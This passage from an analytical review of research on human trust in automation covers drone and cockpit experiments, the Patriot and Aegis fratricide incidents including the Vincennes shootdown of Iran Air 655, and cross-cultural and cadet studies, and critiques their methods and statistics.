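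Expertise may still help, because fighter pilots are used to flying in formation with people of different ability and may be quicker to see that one drone's problems are unrelated to the others. Researchers could test this by having students use the pilots' simulator and pilots do the students' desktop task. If both groups trusted each drone separately in the simulator but neither did in the desktop task, the task rather than expertise would explain the difference between pilots and students.

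Lyons told Dolan that the findings need to be replicated in other samples and settings, and that researchers should test their theories on people other than students where possible. The study gives them good reason to do so, though it cannot show that an effect found in students is absent in pilots.

### Accuracy, workload and use in newer studies

Scielzo and Lin put pilots and novices in the same simulator. All 28 participants flew four missions against enemy air defences, with help from four drones. In each mission, they had to decide whether each of five radar contacts was a real target or a decoy. A tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into a confidence score, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

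The scores were correct throughout one mission and wrong throughout another. In a third, they were correct for the first three contacts and wrong for the last two, and in the fourth this order was reversed. Trust averaged 3.82 out of 5 in the two missions that began with correct scores and 2.37 in the two that began with wrong ones.

Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchored trust, because trust did not change significantly when the accuracy of the scores changed during a mission. But the missions that began well also had more correct scores overall, at least three out of five, compared with at most two in those that began badly. Someone who gave every score equal weight would also have trusted the system more in the two missions that began well. A fairer test of first impressions would compare two missions with equal numbers of right and wrong scores in opposite orders.

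The pilots had a higher propensity to trust technology than the novices (3.96 against 3.58 out of 5), but they were also 17 years older on average. In this sample, older people tended to score higher on propensity, though not significantly. The difference may have come from age, flying experience or both.

Scielzo and Lin reported the effect of accuracy on trust for pilots and novices combined, so their study cannot show whether the two groups responded to accuracy to the same degree. It still supports the general finding that accurate advice raises trust, in a setting much closer to a real cockpit than most.

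Accuracy had less influence on behaviour in an experiment with 17 active-duty US Army aviators, reported in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). The aviators did four tasks at once on a computer: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring a system and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation, which was 70% reliable in two of the four five-minute trials and 90% in the other two.

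The aviators used the automation about as much at 70% as at 90%. They may not have noticed the difference in five minutes, or they may have found even the worse version better than doing everything themselves. Using automation for 10% more of the time was associated with a score about one point higher.

The type of task made a clear difference to whether aviators turned on the automation without a prompt. They did so in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. When the computer suggested using automation, they were more likely to agree if their workload was high, but they did not feel that the automation reduced their workload.

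Neither propensity to trust nor scores on the Jian scale predicted how much the aviators used the automation. Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour, and advise against using questionnaires alone to predict what aviators will do. The advice is sensible, but 17 people are too few to show that propensity has no effect. A study of that size would reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.6 or more between propensity and use, and would very likely miss one as small as the 0.14 that Chien found between trust and following advice in 360 students.

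Workload may be easier to change than propensity. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system to help pilots divide their attention between watching an autopilot and doing other combat tasks. Participants flew in a real aircraft during live combat manoeuvres, with autonomous agents that only appeared to be in control. With the attention system, they performed better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload.

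This doesn't necessarily mean their trust was better calibrated. More trust would be an improvement if they had distrusted a good autopilot, but dangerous if the autopilot often failed. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to vary how well the autopilot flew and see whether the attention system also helped pilots trust the autopilot less when it flew badly.

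## Air-defence crews using Patriot and Aegis

Air-defence crews see most aircraft only as symbols on a screen, and may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire at one. They may kill people on their own side if they trust a wrong alert, or be hit by a missile if they reject a correct one.

The US Army uses Patriot on land, and the US Navy uses Aegis on warships. Both systems track objects by radar and guide missiles towards them. Crews can choose how much of this work to automate (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*). The settings have different names on each system, but the main choices are similar.

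| Setting | What the machine does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows an object's position, speed and signals | Decides what it is and whether to fire |
| Automatic identification | Also labels it, for example as friendly, unknown or hostile | Decides whether to fire |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Also picks out the threatening targets | Orders the launch |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at targets that meet preset conditions | Can stop the engagement |

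Both systems also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio query prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. An aircraft that doesn't reply isn't necessarily hostile, because its transponder may be broken.

### The Tornado over Kuwait

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) contains the findings of the British board of inquiry.

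The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. It seemed to be coming straight at them. They sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

| Source of the problem | What the board found |
|---|---|
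| Machine | The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. |
| Crew | They fired at a target that the system would probably have reclassified if they had waited. |
| Organisation | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of IFF, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Planners had not allowed for Patriot's position when they chose routes for returning aircraft. |

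The crew trusted a wrong alert, but they had also checked it, and the check failed for a reason they could not see. The machine's failure was also partly organisational, because the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. The board thought the criteria should have been narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

US Central Command put more emphasis on the Tornado's failed transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Army admitted a wider problem with training in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Patriot control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded.

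### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Over 30 days, crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period.

How far a crew should trust an alert depends on these numbers. Suppose the system detects all nine missiles and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It will produce about four false alerts, so nearly a third of its 13 alerts will be wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same system would still produce about four false alerts, but they would make up less than half a percent of the total. A level of trust that suits a heavy missile attack can therefore be far too high when there are few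 missiles and many friendly aircraft.

The board thought heavy attacks would require a largely automatic system and operators trained to trust its software, but that this approach suited this war poorly. It also criticised the poor connections between air-defence units and the encrypted form of IFF, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war. A battery crew that could not see the wider air picture had little chance of working out that an alert was probably false.

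Breaking Defense reports that two of 11 Patriot launches brought down allied aircraft. This 18% figure leaves out any false alerts that crews rejected, so it is not the rate of false alerts.

The other aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April 2003. By then the Army had introduced measures to put people firmly in control. Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Both batteries reported a missile to the command centre, which ordered one of them to prepare to launch. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

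Central Command did not explain in its published summary why the batteries misidentified the jet, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Without that explanation, it is hard to judge how much the two matching reports should have reassured the command centre. If the same software weakness produced both, the second added little evidence that the identification was correct. John Hawley, an Army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, warned that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. Asking more people to approve a launch helps only if they can notice when an alert is wrong.

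### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes made a different kind of mistake when they shot down an Iranian airliner with about 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's accounts with the ship's data tapes.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and equipment off desks in the combat information centre. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, and flew towards the ship. Intelligence had warned of a possible attack that weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to the same airfield. The missiles hit the airliner seven minutes after take-off.

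| | Recorded data | What members of the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| IFF signal | Mode III, which civil and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, a military signal, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside a civil air corridor, just over three nautical miles from its centre | Unlike the airliners they had seen, and possibly turning to attack |

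The mistaken IFF reading probably resulted from how the equipment worked. The crew member in charge of identification had selected Flight 655 on a separate IFF display as it left the airfield. The area the display queried did not move with the aircraft, and the operator left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator saw the Mode II code, attributed it to the airliner and announced an F-14.

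The altitude reports are harder to explain. Reports to the captain were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, although the coordinator's own console would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously changes the evidence to fit what they expect. The investigators also considered whether the coordinator had simply read out the falling distance and others had heard it as altitude.

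Captain Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He was watching the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft. The large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. His main air-defence adviser had the correct altitude on a console directly ahead, but trusted the colleagues who reported a descent ("I had no reason to doubt them") and passed on their reports without checking.

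Like Skitka's students, officers on the Vincennes acted against what their instruments showed, but they were following their colleagues rather than an automated aid. The investigators thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on data from Aegis.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and could have attacked from its true altitude.

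### What Aegis did and did not identify

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which is mainly about an experiment with cadets, repeats the claim and presents the accident as a case of algorithm aversion. The official investigation doesn't support this account. Crowe noted that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it tracked, and that this still required human judgement. The crew had first entered the aircraft as unknown and assumed hostile, then tagged it as an F-14.

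The system's data were accurate and consistent with a climbing airliner, but they did not rule out a fighter, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil routes. The crew misread or overlooked evidence that should have made them doubt the F-14 label, but they did not reject a correct recommendation.

*The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, attributes more of the mistake to Aegis. According to this account, Aegis had changed Flight 655's track number and given the old one to a U.S. Navy jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, the crew correctly answered that the jet was descending. The 1988 data show the old number on a distant aircraft flying at 448 knots, so a mix-up is plausible. But U.S. Department of Defense investigators ruled out a related fault in the data link between ships and did not explain the reported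 descent this way.

People who were not at the Vincennes's consoles may have trusted Aegis too much. The admiral commanding the task force could not check the ship's data himself, and agreed to the engagement partly because he trusted the system. On the nearby USS Sides, Captain Carlson judged the aircraft to be an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes's crew, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command. He assumed that their Aegis radar gave them a better picture than he had.

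### Do doctrine and training explain the difference?

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army encouraged Patriot crews to favour the machine, while the Navy encouraged Aegis crews to favour human judgement. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Training relied on rote drills, and the system's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews another reason to trust it. In at least some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the launch, as that mode requires.

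On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warns them that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment may not be working properly. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither the Patriot approach nor the Aegis approach removes the risk of an accident, but that each affects how crews use much the same technology.

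The British board and the Defense Science Board both found that crews had learned to trust the system, so the evidence about the Army is fairly strong. The evidence about the Navy is weaker because the manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident, and may partly reflect lessons from it. The manual also tells crews to assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and they cannot get the correct IFF reply. A Patriot crew following that advice could well have shot down the Tornado too.

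A more basic problem with comparing the two services through these accidents is that the circumstances also differed. Patriot had labelled the Tornado as a missile, while Aegis left the crew to identify Flight 655. The Patriot crew were cut off from other units, and the Vincennes was in a gun battle. The accidents happened 15 years apart, and the crews faced different threats. Any of these differences could have affected what the crews did, whatever their service had taught them.

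Circumstances mattered within the Navy. The captain of the Sides, 18 nautical miles from the Vincennes, saw the same airliner and did not consider it a threat, but it was not heading directly for his ship.

Accidents are also a poor sample of decisions because they include the times a crew fired at the wrong aircraft, but not the times a crew doubted a false alert and waited. In the month before the Vincennes accident, US ships in the task force challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners. These figures give some idea of how often crews dealt with a suspicious aircraft without shooting it down, but they do not show what Aegis displayed or whether the crews believed it. To compare the services fairly, researchers could give Army and Navy crews the same simulated tracks and count how many right and wrong alerts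 each group accepted.

*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a rival explanation based on how the military buys software. It attributes Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture could not have prevented it. That may be true of the false alert, which narrower software criteria could have prevented, but culture may still have contributed to the deaths. Different training might have led the crew to wait until the Tornado's path changed.

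### Changes after the accidents

After the Vincennes accident, the investigators recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF query area follow the selected aircraft. They also wanted crews to practise telling airliners from attackers, and asked for research on stress in combat. These recommendations address the mistakes better than a general instruction to put more trust in Aegis, or less.

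After the Patriot incidents, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to IFF. The British recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. According to the Ministry of Defence, they were carrying out these recommendations by May 2004.

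There is little evidence about how well any of this worked. The Army's first safety measures did not stop Patriot from shooting down the F/A-18 less than two weeks after the Tornado. The official reports were written too soon to cover the effects of the later changes. A long period without an accident would also be hard to interpret, because crews may have faced fewer difficult decisions.

The Navy has not eliminated such accidents either. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another aircraft, as Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos*. Both aviators ejected safely. Neither this one accident nor the years before it can show whether the reforms after 1988 worked. A better test would be to put crews in a simulator before and after a change in training, mix a few mislabelled friendly aircraft with real threats, and count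 both the friendly aircraft they shot down and the threats they let through.

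## Students in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey

Patriot and Aegis crews are hard to compare because they used different systems against different threats. Chien, Lewis and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Effect of Culture on Trust in Automation* by having students in three countries supervise the same simulated drones. The researchers wanted to know whether findings from mostly American samples hold in other cultures, and whether any effects are smaller or reversed there.

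### Dignity, face and honour

The researchers chose the countries to be as different as possible according to two theories of culture. The newer one, by Leung and Cohen, groups cultures by where people get their sense of worth. In a dignity culture, such as the United States, worth comes from within, and people tend to trust others until they have a reason not to. In a face culture, such as Taiwan, worth depends on how others see a person's conduct within a stable hierarchy. Institutions enforce the rules, so people can deal with each other smoothly without much trust. In an honour culture, such as Turkey, worth comes from both sources. The hierarchy is unstable and people have to defend their standing, so trust starts low and grows slowly.

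The older theory is Hofstede's, which scores countries on several dimensions. The researchers used three: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance (how threatened they feel by unclear situations) and individualism. On Hofstede's scores, the United States is by far the most individualist of the three countries, while Turkey has the highest power distance and uncertainty avoidance.

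Chien and colleagues made ten predictions, including that Americans would start with the most trust. They expected Taiwanese students to recover their trust fastest after a failure, because they might see the automation as an authority, and Turkish students to recover it slowest. They also expected both groups to check the automation's work more often than Americans, the Turkish students out of distrust and the Taiwanese students because people in their culture monitor whether others follow norms. Both theories behind these predictions describe how people treat each other, so the predictions assume that people treat software in much the same way.

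### The drones and the target finder

The study used 120 students each from the University of Pittsburgh, National Chengchi University in Taipei and Özyeğin University in Istanbul. Their average age was 20 to 22, and about 70% were women. None had supervised drones before, and all had gone to school in the country they represented. Chien used the same students' answers to finish the trust scale.

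After 20 minutes of training, each student supervised five drones in two ten-minute sessions. In one session the drones flew twice as fast, so they reached their targets sooner and the student had more work to do. When a drone arrived, the student saw a low-resolution picture and decided whether it contained an assigned target. Students pressed "Hit" to attack or "Safe" to call off the attack. They could press "Check" first to get a sharper picture, but it took three seconds to appear. After each decision, they learned whether it was right. They also had to keep the drones away from each other and from danger zones.

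An automated target finder put a coloured border around each picture.

| Border | Meaning | Help with the picture | Correct in the reliable version | Correct in the unreliable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Target likely | Box around the suspected target | 80% | 80% |
| Yellow | Target possible | Box around the suspected target | 80% | 20% |
| Green | Target unlikely | No box | 80% | 80% |
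| Average of the three colours | | | 80% | 60% |

Half the students in each country used each version. The researchers told them that the automation was fairly reliable but not perfect.

In the unreliable version, the yellow border was wrong four times out of five. A student who noticed this could do best by disagreeing with the aid and pressing "Safe" whenever the border appeared.

### Trust before and after the task

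Students filled in the general part of the trust scale before the task. The averages were 3.69 out of 5 in the United States, 3.48 in Taiwan and 3.26 in Turkey, and all three differences were significant. This supports the prediction that Americans would start with the most trust.

Turkey's last place is less certain because it depends on the three items about process, including the one with the doubtful Turkish translation described earlier. Without those items, the averages would be about 3.5 for the United States, 3.3 for Taiwan and 3.4 for Turkey.

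After each session, students rated their trust in the target finder itself. Those with the reliable version trusted it more (p < 0.001). Chien and colleagues conclude that reliability raises trust regardless of culture, but they report the effect only for the whole sample, not for each country. Turkish students trusted the reliable version significantly less than Taiwanese students did, while the gap for the unreliable version was not significant. This may mean that reliability mattered less to the Turkish students, or it may be chance. To find out, the researchers would need to test whether the effect of reliability differed between the two groups.

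Faster drones slightly raised trust among Taiwanese and Turkish students but did not affect trust among Americans. Several earlier American studies had found lower trust when the workload was heavier. Chien and colleagues suggest that students made more decisions in the fast sessions and so got more feedback on the target finder.

### Less trust but also less checking

The table combines results from the paper and from Chien's dissertation on the same students. Over-reliance is the share of decisions in which a student followed a wrong suggestion.

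| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per picture | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Checks per picture, reliable version | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Checks per picture, unreliable version | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Correct decisions | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Suggestions followed | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Over-reliance, all decisions | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Over-reliance after the first failure | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
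| Over-reliance after failures in general | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The prediction about checking failed. Turkish students trusted the target finder least yet checked it least, while Taiwanese and American students checked about equally often. At the simulated dairy plant, operators who trusted the automation more monitored it less, and some researchers treat a lack of checking as a sign of trust. By that measure, the Turkish students would have seemed to trust the target finder most.

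The Turkish students may have had less time to check. Among students without automated help with navigation, the Turkish group's drones came too close to each other about a third more often than those of the other two groups. The Turkish students also spent less time using computers, about 18 hours a week against 25 for the Americans and 31 for the Taiwanese. A student struggling to keep five drones apart may not want to wait three seconds for a better picture. However, making the drones faster did not significantly reduce checking, which counts against this explanation.

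The prediction that Turkish students would be slowest to recover was also not supported, at least in their behaviour. After the first failure, they followed 62% of suggestions, compared with 65% for Taiwanese students and 56% for Americans, but these differences were not significant. Students rated their trust only at the end of each session, so the experiment cannot show how quickly that trust recovered.

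Turkish students over-relied most after a first failure, and the difference was significant. But over-reliance also depends on how often the suggestions were wrong. Based on the published shares, the target finder was wrong in about 63% of these decisions for Americans, 58% for Taiwanese students and 67% for Turkish students. Turkish students had slightly more chances to follow bad advice, but they also followed a larger share of it, about two-thirds, compared with nearly 60% for Taiwanese students and about half for Americans.

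These error rates are strangely high for an aid that should have been wrong 20% to 40% of the time, and the researchers do not explain them. The difference in over-reliance also did not last, since American and Turkish students over-relied equally often after failures in general.

Chien and colleagues describe some other predictions as confirmed or partly supported, but they have little evidence for them. For example, they predicted that encouragement from an organisation would raise trust and reliance most in a face culture, but they did not vary the encouragement. They also predicted that Turkish students would take longer to reach the same level of trust, but lower Turkish ratings after two short sessions do not show whether those students would have reached it with more time.

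### Reliability, nationality and compliance

Compliance, here agreement with red and yellow alerts, seems to depend almost entirely on reliability. Chien and colleagues report an effect size of 0.77 for reliability and a non-significant 0.003 for country, where effect size is the share of variation a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. For agreement with correct alerts only, the effect sizes are 0.95 for reliability and 0.05 for country.

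Much of the reliability effect may come from how the researchers calculated agreement. They divided the number of agreements by the number of decisions, and the unreliable version gave students far fewer correct alerts to agree with. In this invented example, a student sees 50 red and 50 yellow alerts in each version, and in both versions accepts 90% of the correct alerts and 30% of the wrong ones.

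| | Reliable version | Unreliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 80 | 50 |
| Wrong alerts | 20 | 50 |
| Correct alerts accepted | 72 | 45 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 6 | 15 |
| Total accepted | 78 | 60 |

Compliance falls from 78% to 60% although the hypothetical student treats correct and wrong alerts the same way as before. Chien and colleagues recognise the same problem with wrong alerts. Students corrected more of them in the unreliable version, probably because there were more to correct. Real students may also have learned to reject yellow alerts, but showing this would require separate acceptance rates for correct and wrong alerts of each colour.

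Trust ratings do not have this problem, and they do not show the same contrast between the effects of reliability and country. In calculations from the published test results, reliability explains about 3% of the variation in trust in the target finder, while country explains about 5% in the slow session and about 2% in the fast one.

Students in every country used the same two versions, so the arithmetic does not explain the small effect of country. Turkish students agreed with alerts about as often as the others, but they accepted fewer correct alerts and rejected fewer wrong ones.

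The statistical tests also treat each student's two sessions as if they came from two different people. The tests have 672 degrees of freedom (720 sessions minus the 48 combinations of conditions), although only 360 students took part. This makes differences between groups of students look more certain than they are.

In the worst case, each student would behave identically in both sessions, and the test statistics for these differences should be half as large. The effect of reliability on trust would still be significant (p of about 0.002), as would the differences between countries in checking (about 0.02) and in over-reliance after a first failure (about 0.03). The effect of reliability on checking would no longer differ significantly between countries, as the p-value would rise from 0.033 to about 0.18.

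### Showing students why

The students also had automated help with navigation. *Influence of Culture, Transparency, Trust, and Degree of Automation on Automation Use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) reports on this second task. The results are not an independent replication because they come from the same people in the same sessions.

The researchers varied how much of the job the automation did and how much of its reasoning students could see. One group had no help. Another saw highlights where drones were about to come too close or enter a danger zone, but had to reroute them by hand. A third could press a button to accept a new route from a planner, which showed neither the problem nor the route. The fourth had both the planner and the highlights. Each group had 30 students from each country.

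| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| New routes accepted, planner alone | 6.6 | 11.3 | 4.3 |
| New routes accepted, planner and highlights | 13.4 | 14.7 | 13.0 |
| Damage from near collisions, no help | 16.3 | 16.4 | 22.1 |
| Damage, planner alone | 14.2 | 12.5 | 21.4 |
| Damage, highlights alone | 11.9 | 13.0 | 17.5 |
| Damage, planner and highlights | 9.4 | 8.9 | 10.4 |

Turkish students accepted only 22% of the routes when they could not see the reason for them. When highlights showed the reason, they accepted about three times as many, nearly as many as the American and Taiwanese students. Their damage score also came close to those of the other two groups, but they still trusted the combined aid less than those groups did.

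This experiment varied what people could see, unlike the study of railway signallers, so it gives better evidence that showing people the reason for an automated decision makes them more willing to accept it. The effect went in the same direction in all three countries and looked much larger in the United States and Turkey than in Taiwan. The researchers found a significant difference between countries when people saw no highlights and no significant difference when they did, but did not report a direct test of whether the effect of the highlights differed by country.

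However, drones spent more time in danger zones when students had the highlights, perhaps because the dots marking these zones were hard to see and students dealt with near collisions first.

Chien and colleagues interpret the Taiwanese students' frequent use of the planner alone as automation bias, which they attribute to respect for an authoritative source. The term fits poorly because the advice was usually good. The planner's routes always avoided the problem, and only 10% of the warnings that triggered them were false. According to the researchers, a student who accepted every route would have prevented all the near collisions and made only a few unnecessary detours. The results are better evidence of disuse by the reluctant American and Turkish students than of misuse by the Taiwanese students.

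### Nationality is a poor measure of culture

In *Relation between Trust Attitudes Toward Automation, Hofstede’s Cultural Dimensions*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues gave the same students a questionnaire about their own values. The students' answers did not match the national scores that had helped justify the choice of countries.

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance, Hofstede (0 to 100) | 40 | 58 | 66 |
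| Power distance, students (1 to 5) | 1.73 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Uncertainty avoidance, Hofstede | 46 | 69 | 85 |
| Uncertainty avoidance, students | 4.18 | 3.55 | 3.92 |
| Individualism, Hofstede | 91 | 17 | 37 |
| Individualism, students | 3.48 | 3.21 | 3.25 |

Based on Hofstede's scores, Turkey should have had the highest power distance but had the lowest, and the United States should have had the lowest uncertainty avoidance but had the highest. Only American individualism matched expectations, and by a small margin. Hofstede's data came from IBM employees between 1967 and 1973, so Chien and colleagues suggest that age, education and experience with automation may explain the mismatch. Students in different countries may also have used the rating scale differently.

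Students who valued individualism more, or disliked uncertainty more, had slightly higher general trust in automation, but each of these values accounted for less than 4% of the variation in trust. Among the Taiwanese students, none of the three values was significantly linked to trust.

The researchers assigned each student a dignity, face or honour culture by nationality rather than measuring it, because no validated questionnaire for individuals existed at the time. If Turkish students check less, the reason may be unrelated to honour.

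Each country was also represented by only one university, and two universities in the same city might differ as much as these three did. The American students came from information science and the others from business, and Chien and colleagues acknowledge that this or unequal computer skills could have affected the results. Sampling several universities per country, with students matched on subject and computer use, would give a better idea of how much nationality matters.

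The researchers suggest that it might be unwise to introduce driverless cars without steering wheels into honour cultures. They are extrapolating a long way from two ten-minute sessions with students in Istanbul. None of the students was a trained operator. Training might shrink the differences between countries by giving everyone the same procedures, or preserve them if each country trains its operators differently.

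### Newer experiments on behaviour

Later studies have recruited larger and older samples, some of which played for money. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, by Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. Each participant played one round of an economic game with either another person or an AI agent.

In one of the games, the first player could end the game with 30 points for each side or trust the second player to share a larger sum. If trusted, the second player could give each side 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. Americans also felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. Before the experiment, the researchers had predicted that people in Japan would exploit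 AI agents too, but they were wrong.

Karpus and colleagues state that they use "culture" to mean country of residence. They also took the American data from an earlier experiment, so the two groups played at different times. The AI agent in these games is a partner with its own payoff, more like somebody else's driverless car than an aid that finds targets for an operator. The result shows that behaviour towards machines can differ between countries, but not that Japanese operators would rely more on an automated aid.

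*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies. In the second, 2,400 people in six countries talked to a chatbot in their own language. As in the drone experiment, the researchers varied the machine's design within each country. Some versions of the chatbot had a human name, an informal tone and varied response times, and some were warmer and more sociable. Participants then answered questions about trust and played a trust game for money.

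The more humanlike chatbot did not raise trust everywhere, and the researchers conclude that a design that raises trust in one country may lower it in another. Such a reversal would be the most dangerous kind of difference for a designer to miss. But the results for single countries are exploratory, with about 100 people per version in each country. The most humanlike version also seemed significantly more human to participants in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not to those in Egypt, India and Japan. If participants in some countries barely noticed the redesign, the lack of an effect on trust there is weak evidence of how people respond to humanlike machines.

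The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes an online experiment on advice from a person or an AI in military and rescue decisions. Participants from OECD countries, mostly wealthy democracies, considered human advisers less capable than AI but more morally trustworthy. Indian participants trusted humans more than AI. The experiment also measured whether people followed the advice. This matters because in the drone experiment, the group that trusted the aid least followed it as often as the others.

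*Reliance on AI in augmented strategic decision-making* (2026) found that managers from "tighter" cultures, those with stricter norms and clearer hierarchies, relied more on AI advice. Government endorsement of AI increased their reliance further, which resembles the prediction about encouragement that the drone experiment never tested. According to SUFE's *Why do managers across countries differ in their reliance on AI?*, a university newsletter article, 172 managers from seven countries responded to written scenarios. That averages about 25 managers per country, and with only seven countries it is hard to separate the effect of tightness from that of wealth or experience with AI.

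## Soldiers and civilians given the same advice

Users of automation may differ as much by occupation as by nationality. This matters to armies because researchers have often studied students in place of soldiers. Pak and colleagues tested that practice by giving the same stories about machines to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, civilian students and older adults.

### Sixteen stories about machines

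The 53 cadets and 59 students were about 19 years old on average, and the 36 older adults were about 70. Each person read 16 short stories online about machines in consumer electronics, banking, transport and health. The machine worked well in eight stories and failed in the other eight. In half of the 16 stories, it only gave information, as a blood glucose meter does, and in the rest it also made decisions, as an insulin pump does. After each story, people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the main character should trust the machine.

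| Average trust | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine worked | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Machine failed | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Machine gave information | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Machine made decisions | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Transport | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Banking | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Health | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

Students rated reliable machines much higher than unreliable ones, but reliability made no significant difference to the ratings of cadets or older adults. Cadets' ratings depended instead on whether the machine made decisions. The difference was greatest in health, where cadets gave 6.2 to machines that provided information and 2.7 to machines that acted on it. Students and older adults trusted machines in transport and consumer electronics more than those in banking and health, while cadets' ratings did not differ significantly between the four domains.

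A researcher who tested only students would conclude that reliability matters a great deal and that it makes no difference whether the machine decides, while one who tested only cadets would conclude the opposite. The students account for the entire difference between the pooled averages of 5.1 for machines that worked and 4.3 for machines that failed, so it is not a general effect of reliability. A complacency questionnaire would not have predicted these differences between groups, because all three had almost identical scores on it.

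Pak and colleagues suggest that military culture teaches cadets to trust their teammates and superiors, and that cadets may treat a machine as a teammate. They also suggest that training with combat systems, where a bad decision can kill, makes cadets distrust machines that make decisions. Both ideas are plausible, but the study did not test either.

The result itself warrants caution. The cadets' ratings for information and decisions (5.8 and 3.5) are very close to the students' ratings for success and failure (5.6 and 3.5). Mislabelled stories in one group's data could produce that pattern. Nothing shows that this happened, but the published description of the stories contradicts itself. Pak and colleagues quote a pacemaker story as an example of a reliable machine and a weather radio story as an example of an unreliable one, while their list of all 16 stories reverses the two.

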